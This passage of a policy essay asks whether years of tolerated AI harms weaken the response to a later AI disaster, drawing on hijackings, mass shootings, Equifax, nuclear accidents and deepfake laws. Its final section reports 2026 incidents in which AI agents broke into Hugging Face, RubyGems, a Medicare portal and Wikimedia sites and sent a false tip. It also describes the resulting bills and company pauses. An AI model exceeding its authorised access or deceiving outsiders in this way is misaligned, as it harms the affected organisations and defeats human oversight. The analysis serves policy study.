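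The pressure came from many kinds of pollution at once, including a large oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, rather than from the earlier Cuyahoga fires, which few people outside Ohio knew about. In November 1968, seven months before the fire that supposedly alerted everyone to the problem, Cleveland's voters had already approved $100 million to clean up the river. Kingdon thought that a symbol catches on when it captures something people already vaguely sense, and the burning river did this very well. It probably helped to pass the Clean Water Act, but Congress might well have passed a similar law without it.

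### American mass shootings

Gun violence is a much better test, because guns cause both routine harm and dramatic events in the United States. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examined 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. It covered only shootings unconnected with gangs or other crimes in which the attacker killed at least four other people, including at least three who were not the attacker's relatives or partners. These shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of all American gun deaths.

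Luca and colleagues also collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in state legislatures, 3,199 of which became law. They compared how gun legislation changed in a state after a shooting there with how it changed in other states over the same period. Shootings are fairly unpredictable, so the difference is a reasonable estimate of their effect. When the researchers assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, they found no effect.

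A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3 per cent. The researchers estimated that about 125 people would have to die in separate gun murders to have as much effect on new bills as one person killed in a mass shooting. This figure is imprecise, and the two groups of victims differ in ways other than how they died. Still, a country that tolerates thousands of gun murders a year reacts strongly when several strangers die at once. A government could plausibly be just as used to AI fraud and still react strongly to the power cut.

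What legislatures did with all these bills depended on who controlled them:

- In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 per cent in the year after a mass shooting.
- In states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, the effect on new laws was not statistically significant.
- Across both, there was no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people. That exception depends on only 11 observations.

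Two people read each law's bill summary and judged whether the law loosened or tightened restrictions. They agreed only 52 per cent of the time. The researchers analysed the 37 per cent of laws on which both readers agreed about the direction. Agreement was no worse for laws passed soon after a shooting, so the disagreements probably didn't create the pattern, but they make its size less certain.

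Florida let teachers carry guns in schools after the 2018 shooting at a school in Parkland. A Republican legislator said this would let "the good guys" stop "the bad". Poliquin also cites a 2021 Texas law that let people carry handguns without a licence, two years after a gunman attacked a supermarket in El Paso. That example is less convincing, because the study found its effect in the first year after a shooting, and over two years something else could have led to the law.

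Voters did not necessarily want looser gun laws. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. But supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents and more likely to write letters or give money. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. A shooting draws attention to guns, and the better-prepared side can use that attention.

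The study doesn't test whether a state's third mass shooting gets a stronger response than its first, and it can't detect national responses because it compares states with one another. National events give some support to the idea that pressure accumulates. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the Senate rejected wider background checks. In May 2022 another gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack in Buffalo, and within about a month Congress passed its first major gun-control law in nearly thirty years. The law was modest, and the balance of power in Congress had changed, but ten more years of shootings had not made legislators less willing to act. Gun-control advocates had also become better organised over that time. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected them to have specific policies ready each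 time the subject returned to the news.

Earlier harms may also have helped Australia respond strongly to the Port Arthur shooting of April 1996, in which a gunman killed 35 people. Australian governments agreed on strict national gun controls within 12 days. The country had already had several mass shootings since 1987, and a national committee had recommended tighter controls in 1990. Australians may have been less used to gun deaths than Americans, since gun murders were much rarer in Australia. But it is hard to tell whether this strengthened the response, because Australia also had a weaker gun lobby and no constitutional right to bear arms.

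### Equifax, 2017

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 147 million Americans. The hackers had used a known software flaw that Equifax should have fixed in March. Americans had already heard about huge breaches at the retailer Target, the health insurer Anthem and the government's own personnel office, so of the four cases, this is the one where we would most expect repetition to weaken the response.

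Equifax's chief executive left within three weeks, and Congress held hearings. In May 2018 Congress made it free to freeze credit records, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in someone else's name. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by regulators, about $4 for each person affected. Congress did not pass a general data security law. In October 2017, with the breach still in the news, the Senate voted to repeal a rule that would have helped customers sue financial companies as a group. The breach did not cause the repeal, since the House had voted for it before anyone outside Equifax knew of the breach, but it wasn't enough to stop the Senate.

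An earlier breach appears to have had more effect on state notification laws, but it also came when more states had none. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals had obtained records on about 163,000 people. Californian law required companies to tell victims about such thefts, and by the end of 2006 more than thirty states had similar laws. The Equifax breach affected about 900 times as many people, but only Alabama and South Dakota passed their first notification laws in the year after it. They were the last two states without one, so no other state could have responded with a first law of this kind.

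This explains the shortage of new notification laws but not the lack of a federal law requiring companies to protect the data properly. Growing used to breaches may have contributed, but the damage was also hard to see. The stolen data never turned up for sale in any obvious way, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Few people could connect a personal loss to Equifax, whereas drivers knew at once when the Colonial Pipeline attack left them without petrol. A country with no history of data breaches might have been just as slow to respond to a theft with so few visible victims. The case therefore supports the no-gain version of the claim somewhat better than the weakening version.

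### What separated the outcomes

The strength of the response seems to depend less on the size of the event than on whether people can see the harm and whether it goes beyond what they have learned to live with. The small river fire of 1969 drew a stronger response than the enormous Equifax breach, which was mostly a larger version of earlier breaches. A threat to crash a plane into a reactor went beyond what people were used to, as does a mass shooting in a country used to gun murders one at a time. On this evidence, a three-day blackout with deaths in hospitals should get a strong response even after years of AI fraud, while an AI-assisted theft of another hundred million records might not.

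The response also depends on the law and the available remedies. The FAA could issue its 1972 order without asking Congress, and airlines had already tried metal detectors. A federal data security law needed a majority that didn't exist. Tolerated harms help if somebody uses the time to develop a remedy, as the FAA haltingly did. If nobody does, pressure to act may rise with no remedy ready to adopt.

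Public pressure can also lead to a policy that the people who first pushed for action oppose, as it did in Republican legislatures after mass shootings. After an AI blackout, companies and agencies that want faster development of defensive AI would have experienced lobbyists and a simple argument, similar to the one for arming teachers. Campaigners who expect accumulated AI harms to produce strict regulation should worry more about which side will have a bill ready than about whether politicians will act.

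### The bias in famous cases

Three of these four cases are well known because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. People remember the 1969 Cuyahoga fire because environmental laws followed it, but hardly anyone cites the fires on the Buffalo River in 1968 or the Rouge River near Detroit in 1969. Similarly, critics of American privacy law cite Equifax because Congress did so little about it. A search for striking cases tends to find the largest responses and the most frustrating failures, and to miss ordinary incidents that led to a minor rule or an unread report.

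The hijackings and the river fires therefore show that a long period of toleration can end in a strong response, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. The mass-shooting study deserves more weight because it covered every shooting the researchers could find that met their definition, including those forgotten outside their state. It found a clear increase in the number of bills and no general increase in stricter laws.

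## What earlier harms leave behind: institutions, dependence and reduced capacity

When the FAA ordered airlines to search every passenger in December 1972, some already had metal detectors because of earlier hijackings. Past harms can affect a later response in this way even after people have stopped thinking about them. They can leave behind institutions that know what to do, but they can also leave responders with more work than they can handle. Meanwhile, the technology that causes the harm may become too useful to switch off.

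### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* cites the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter and concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards. By December, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspected plants and shared the results among its members, so the managers of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers.

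INPO could do nothing about Soviet reactors, but it gave plant operators around the world a working organisation to copy when they set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The new association was weaker because INPO works within one country's laws and can impose tighter sanctions, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

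Governments also had something to copy. Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, called for new treaties. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on the text of two treaties by 15 August. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. One treaty obliges a country to warn others "forthwith" if an accident could send dangerous radiation across their borders. The other sets out how to ask for help, but lets each country decide whether to give it.

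The experts could work so quickly because much of the text already existed. In January 1985, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation." The 1979 Three Mile Island accident may have prompted the guidelines, since the agency's experts started work on them in 1982. But the IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance as early as 1967, so the accident was at most one cause.

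### Fukushima's voluntary plan

In March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, an accident with the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Six months later the IAEA's board adopted an action plan that "strongly encouraged" countries to let outsiders check their plants but did not require them to. Canada said people would see the plan as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal (2011). Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina were the main opponents of giving the IAEA more authority, and the United States was also content to leave safety to national regulators.

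The Option Space, an online publication, compares several such cases to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It argues that Chernobyl produced treaties because the harm crossed borders, the cause was clear, and a trusted agency already had the expertise to draft them quickly. This is plausible, but a capable institution was not enough in 2011, when the same agency had 25 more years of experience.

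Governments also asked for very different things after the two accidents. The 1986 conventions covered warnings and help after an accident, which required little of governments. In 2011 Germany, Canada and others wanted outsiders to inspect working plants. Chernobyl had not led to such inspections either. The American government resisted binding international safety standards because it feared that countries would settle for the lowest common denominator, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors. So the response to Fukushima may look weak partly because governments had already made the easy agreements after Chernobyl.

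If the imagined power cut spread to a neighbouring country, governments might likewise agree within months to warn each other about runaway agents. Persuading them to accept foreign inspections of their AI companies would be much harder, however shocked they were.

### South Korea's testing law

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS, and he infected 28 people. The outbreak grew to 186 confirmed cases. Government laboratories could not keep up with the testing, and the hospitals that helped had to use kits meant only for research because the regulator had not approved any for diagnosis.

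South Korea then changed the rules under its Medical Device Act so that the regulator could authorise unapproved test kits in an emergency. The regulator first used this power in August 2016, for Zika and MERS kits, according to Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* reports that the infectious disease budget more than doubled in 2016, from about $59 million to $137 million.

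South Korea took about 60 days to get private laboratories ready to test for Zika, but only 10 days for COVID-19. The government asked manufacturers for kits on 28 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, and 47 medical institutions began testing on 7 February, raising national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Park, Kim and Lee, who work for the agency that ran the programme, report these figures in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (2025).

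Testing improved after 2015, although in both outbreaks hospitals started it about 18 days after the first reported case. In 2015 they used unapproved kits, and the number of new patients was already falling. In 2020 they had kits that the authorities had checked, and they were ready 11 days before officials reported the case that exposed a huge cluster in the city of Daegu. But *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought the country's preparations were insufficient, partly because it had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases.

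The United States had passed an emergency law of this kind in 2004, after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. It authorised a COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, the same day as South Korea, but then fell far behind in testing. Kim argues that this was because each country had built its system around its last emergency. The Americans had prepared to hand out drugs after a biological attack, whereas the Koreans had prepared to find infected people. The United States authorised vaccines quickly, while South Korea, whose rule covered only medical devices, was slower. But the American testing delay also had other causes, including faulty first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would have held up testing under almost any law.

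South Korea was fortunate that COVID-19 resembled MERS, while Britain's influenza plan was little use against a coronavirus. South Korea's experience is good evidence that handling a harm can strengthen the response to a similar one. It provides no evidence on whether South Korea would have done worse in 2020 if it had tolerated MERS than if it had never had MERS.

### What could act in an AI emergency

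By October 2026, governments had several bodies and powers that they could use in the imagined power cut.

| Body or power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's reporting law (New York's starts in January 2027) | Make the developer report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Does not oblige officials to suspend the model |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it | Enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and the procedures suit investigations better than emergencies |
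| Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test the model and advise ministers | Rely on companies' cooperation |
| CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its 2025 playbook for AI incidents | Share technical information between companies and agencies | The playbook is voluntary |
| US Department of Energy | Give orders to grid companies once the president declares a grid security emergency | Cannot give orders to the AI developer |

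The energy department's power has another gap. For attacks through computer networks, the law refers to "a malicious act", and lawyers could dispute whether an AI agent with no human attacker behind it had committed one.

Only the European Commission has a clear legal power to take an AI model off the market, and it has had little time to practise using it. South Korea's officials had already used their emergency rule for Zika, which is partly why they could use it for COVID-19 in 10 days. An AI regulator could practise on small incidents, for example by timing how long it takes to get an AI agent's logs from a company after a hospital loses its records for an afternoon.

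Few of these bodies were created in response to AI fraud. The Option Space traces many of them to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew attention to AI without causing a disaster. A country with little AI crime could therefore have the same institutions as a country with a lot of it. Handling fraud does have some useful results, such as contacts between banks and the police, but it doesn't teach anyone how to stop an AI agent on a company's servers. This fits the no-gain version of the claim.

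### When switching it off costs too much

A government may also respond weakly because its economy has come to depend on the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is cheap to change early on, when people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people have built their work and homes around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Planning cities differently would have been cheap then, but nobody knew of the later harms that would have been a reason to do it.

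AI is moving into that later stage quickly. According to Eurostat, 8 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, when the share among large businesses was 55 per cent. These figures measure use, not dependence. They count a company that writes its advertisements with a chatbot, and could stop tomorrow, the same way as a utility that couldn't stop so quickly because it has replaced its night shift with an agent.

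Suppose a government halts a type of AI agent if the damage it expects to prevent, H, is greater than the cost of the halt, K. If officials put H at €3 billion and K is €1 billion, they order the halt. Ten years later, the same halt would cost €5 billion because far more companies use the agents. The government now lets them run, even though its officials are as alarmed as before. Habituation would lower the officials' estimate of H, whereas dependence raises K, but an outside observer would see the same inaction in either case. In the toy model of accumulated pressure, dependence would raise the threshold for action without anyone growing used to harm.

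This makes it hard to prove that tolerated harms weaken the later response. Countries that use a lot of AI will probably have more AI crime, and they will also find AI harder to restrict. A researcher comparing countries could therefore find the weakest responses in those that tolerated the most AI crime, even if the crime had no effect on the response.

### Telling dependence from habituation

One way to distinguish dependence from habit is to look at which measures a government avoids. Dependence makes it hard to stop using a technology, but not to inspect it. People who have got used to the harm should have little interest in doing either. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, yet after Fukushima President Nicolas Sarkozy called for mandatory safety inspections, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. We would expect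 this from a country that depends on nuclear power but still worries about accidents. France is only one case, however, and the countries that opposed inspections may have been motivated more by sovereignty than by dependence or habit.

Dependence on a technology can make a drastic measure hard to keep up, even when it doesn't prevent the measure. Japan had got nearly 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but by May 2012 it had no reactors running. Two months later it restarted two of them because officials feared power shortages around Osaka. An AI company's customers might likewise accept a halt for a week after a blackout, then demand their agents back.

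The arrival of a substitute is another useful test. If dependence is the obstacle, the response should get stronger when people can replace the technology, even if the harm hasn't changed. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry fought regulation for about ten years. Then DuPont, a major producer, developed profitable alternatives and came to support regulation, which helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. This suggests that dependence mattered a good deal. But researchers had also discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, so it's hard to tell how much of the stronger response was due to the substitutes and how much to alarm about the hole.

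An experiment could separate dependence from habituation more cleanly. Researchers would randomly vary the history of AI fraud that participants read about and how much disruption would follow from switching off the agents that caused the power cut. If support for a halt fell only when the disruption would be severe, that would suggest dependence. If support fell after a history of fraud even when a halt would cause little disruption, that would suggest habituation. The study would work better with officials than with the public, because officials have more practice weighing such disruption.

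If habituation is the problem, it makes sense to keep reminding people how bad AI crime is, but reminders will achieve little if the problem is dependence. In that case, governments would do better to make sure that hospitals and grid companies can run for a week without their AI tools, which would make a halt much easier to order.

### The accumulative hypothesis

Repeated harms might also leave a society less able to respond, however worried its people are. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes by which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely powerful AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some further shock brings it down. The argument has these steps:

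1. Different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as fraud, false news or job losses.
2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society connected to it, but not through all of them.
3. The disruptions meet and make each other worse. For example, false news makes people distrust the officials who are trying to calm a financial panic.
4. As damage builds up, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.
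5. A triggering event then causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040 and begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI, crash. After years of deepfakes, people do not believe official announcements, and riots hinder repairs. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

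Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is a poor example of collapse because most economies recovered within a few years. Interconnection also lets countries get help from elsewhere. Unlike a medieval city under siege, a country that loses its transformers can buy new ones abroad.

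Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work, and she proposes monitoring for signs that a society is near a critical threshold. But she says researchers have not yet identified reliable signs or checked the model against historical data. Until they do, almost any run of bad news could count as evidence for the hypothesis, and it would be hard to say what counts against it.

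The weakening version of the claim needs only the fourth step, not a collapse. If years of AI crime made institutions worse at correcting problems, the response to the power cut would suffer even if everyone in the country demanded action. But a disruption can also lead people to repair the system, as happened in nuclear safety and South Korean testing. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but doesn't explain when a harm will lead to repairs and when it will cause lasting damage.

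### Are the responders already overloaded?

Queueing theory shows why a heavy caseload could matter. If staff are busy for a share ρ of their time, then in the simplest model the average case waits for

ρ / (1 − ρ) × the time needed to deal with one case.

When staff are busy half of the time, a new case waits about as long as one case takes to handle. When they are busy 90 per cent of the time, it waits about nine times as long, and at 98 per cent, about 49 times as long. If cases arrive as fast as staff can handle them, or faster, the backlog keeps growing. A modest rise in fraud could therefore cause very long delays at an agency that was already near capacity.

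Officials would move a blackout to the front of that queue, but an early sign of trouble might have to wait. If a utility reported that an unknown program had logged in to one of its test systems, the report would look like hundreds of others and wait with them. Overload is therefore more likely to make the government miss an early warning than to stop it from acting after a blackout.

Some agencies have more work than they can process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a database that rates newly discovered software flaws, and security teams use the ratings to decide what to fix first. The institute fell behind in February 2024, and by September about 18,000 flaws were waiting for analysis, according to the security company VulnCheck. In March 2025 the institute said the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32 per cent in 2024. Britain's National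 Audit Office reported in 2022 that fraud made up about 41 per cent of crime in England and Wales but occupied only about 1 per cent of police staff.

This evidence doesn't show that AI harms weakened the agencies. The British figures date from before AI fraud was common, and they reflect how police chiefs chose to use their staff. CISA lost about a third of its employees in 2025, mainly because the government cut its workforce. Those cuts probably reduced its capacity more than a year of extra AI incidents would have, and a country with no AI crime could make the same cuts and respond just as badly to a major incident.

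Responders can also learn from a heavy caseload. The FBI had already been investigating the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack for months, and named it within days of the attack. In Ukraine, the Russian hackers who had caused blackouts in 2015 and 2016 tried again in April 2022, but Ukrainian defenders caught most of the attack before it could cut off large numbers of people. They had spent the years in between studying the earlier attacks, with considerable foreign help. The hackers still caused a power cut that October.

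## What happened after sexual deepfakes and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence on tolerated harms comes from other technologies, but two AI harms now have enough history to test the claim directly. For years, governments tolerated software for making fake nude images, until a scandal in early 2026 led to investigations and a European ban. From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their own agents broke into other organisations' systems.

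### Fake nudes before 2026

In June 2019 an anonymous developer began selling DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. He withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but people had already copied it. Since then, people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

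The early laws were narrow and dealt mainly with people who shared sexual deepfakes. Virginia made it a crime from July 2019 to share them in order to harass someone, and California gave victims a right to sue from 2020. Most other American states later passed similar laws, and sharing the images became an offence in England and Wales in January 2024. Victims first had to find out who had shared the images, and the companies that sold the software faced little legal risk.

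The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May, nearly six years after DeepNude appeared. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives approved it by 409 votes to 2, so it seems more likely that the delay came mainly from few members thinking the matter urgent than from opposition in Congress. That would be consistent with Congress having tolerated the harm.

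The act placed no requirements on the makers of the software. It also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so this duty did not yet apply when the biggest scandal began.

### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

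Officials in several countries reacted within weeks:

- On 10 and 11 January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.
- On 12 January, Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation of X.
- On 14 January, California's attorney general began investigating xAI. X said that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.
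- On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

In May, EU lawmakers approved a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December and covers both selling and using such systems in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Entrevue reports that the ban also covers services without adequate safeguards against this kind of misuse, so a general chatbot like Grok could fall under it.

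The ban goes further than the earlier laws because it applies to the tool as well as the image. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content after the damage was done was nowhere near enough (StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026)). Such removal is most of what the Take It Down Act requires of platforms.

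It is too early to say whether the ban will work. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline for appointing one, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, but its guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

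### Did the years of toleration matter?

Toleration seems to have delayed action against the tools by years. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the means to deal with the problem "and perhaps also sufficient determination". The delay left regulators with a harder task, because the handful of programs that existed in 2019 has grown into an industry, much of it outside Europe.

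It is much harder to argue that toleration weakened the response to Grok. Governments that had done little about undressing apps for six years acted within about two weeks of the first images. They already had some of the powers and plans they needed, which a country encountering sexual deepfakes for the first time in January 2026 would have lacked. Ofcom and the Commission could open cases quickly because both had recently gained powers over online platforms. Britain had announced a plan to outlaw the apps in December 2025, before the scandal, as Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reported. The EU was already revising its AI Act, mostly to postpone and simplify it, so supporters of a ban could add one to a bill already headed for a vote.

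Years of campaigning by victims and a series of partial laws helped. A country that had only tolerated the images would have had neither, so it doesn't follow that toleration itself helped.

Grok also differed from the apps in ways that have little to do with toleration. Abraham and colleagues, who studied the deepfake incidents, thought regulators had failed partly because they had nobody to contact, whereas xAI was a large, easily identified company. The Commission was already in dispute with X and had fined it €120 million in December 2025. Politicians had a personal interest too. Grok's victims included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a study published in 2026 found fifty members of the European Parliament associated with deepfake pornography. For these reasons, a stronger response to Grok than to a hundred obscure websites could be expected even if nobody had got used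 to the websites.

### What the agents did

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also broken into other organisations soon followed, according to The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*. Kapoor and Narayanan describe one of the main disclosures, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* covers another.

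| Became public | What the agents had done | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Broken into Hugging Face | A private company |
| From late July | Broken into other organisations, in cases disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google | Several organisations |
| 11 September | Attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, before the Hugging Face break-in | The library, and potentially programmers who rely on it |
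| 24 September | Opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June | The Australian government |
| Late September | Targeted the websites of three US federal agencies | The US government |
| Early October | Made unauthorised edits on sites run by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia | Wikimedia, which thinks the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May |
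| Early October | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website | Nobody, because a spam filter caught it |

Nobody has reported an injury from any of these incidents. The main damage was unauthorised access, the work of cleaning up and a loss of trust.

Australians learned of the intrusion at the Medicare portal two months after the one at Hugging Face became public, even though the Medicare intrusion happened first. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public two weeks later. A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about, so part of any delay in these cases is due to the companies.

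There may be many more cases. On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of agents behaving problematically. This number is hard to interpret because, according to Digital Trends, it includes some ordinary safety tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

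### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system in an emergency, and defying the order could bring penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In the imagined power cut, the act would give the American government the power over developers that it currently lacks.

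But the bill would probably not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers a system only if that system earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, so the bill could exclude a powerful new model for its first months on the market.

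Other bills followed, and their aims differ widely, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and news reports show.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
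| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) | Have a government standards body set security standards for organisations that use agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

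The bill that seemed most likely to pass before the November elections had a different origin. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating it largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributed this account to people close to the talks. It is some evidence against the view that only visible damage moves politicians. But the talks did not lead to a quick law either. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone.

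On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the attacks. Its chair, Josh Hawley, argued that if an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, its makers should be responsible. Other Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Senator Ashley Moody also raised AI-powered fraud and harm to children. She was only one senator, but her questions show how anger about a familiar AI harm can carry over to a new one instead of remaining directed at the banks and the police.

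### Investigations, pauses and the White House accord

Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 10 September, and California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating several AI companies. It is doubtful that the agent incidents prompted this inquiry, because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

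The companies moved faster than the government. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in late September it paused most work on its most capable models, including tests that let them use outside tools. It kept selling its existing products throughout. It also set up a new system for disclosing incidents and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development.

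Companies that had not been attacked also made changes. Several American banks restricted what their agents could access and how long they could run, and made plans to keep operating if they had to switch an agent off (Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It describes internal controls and outside audits that companies should adopt. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

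### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Later that month, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members.

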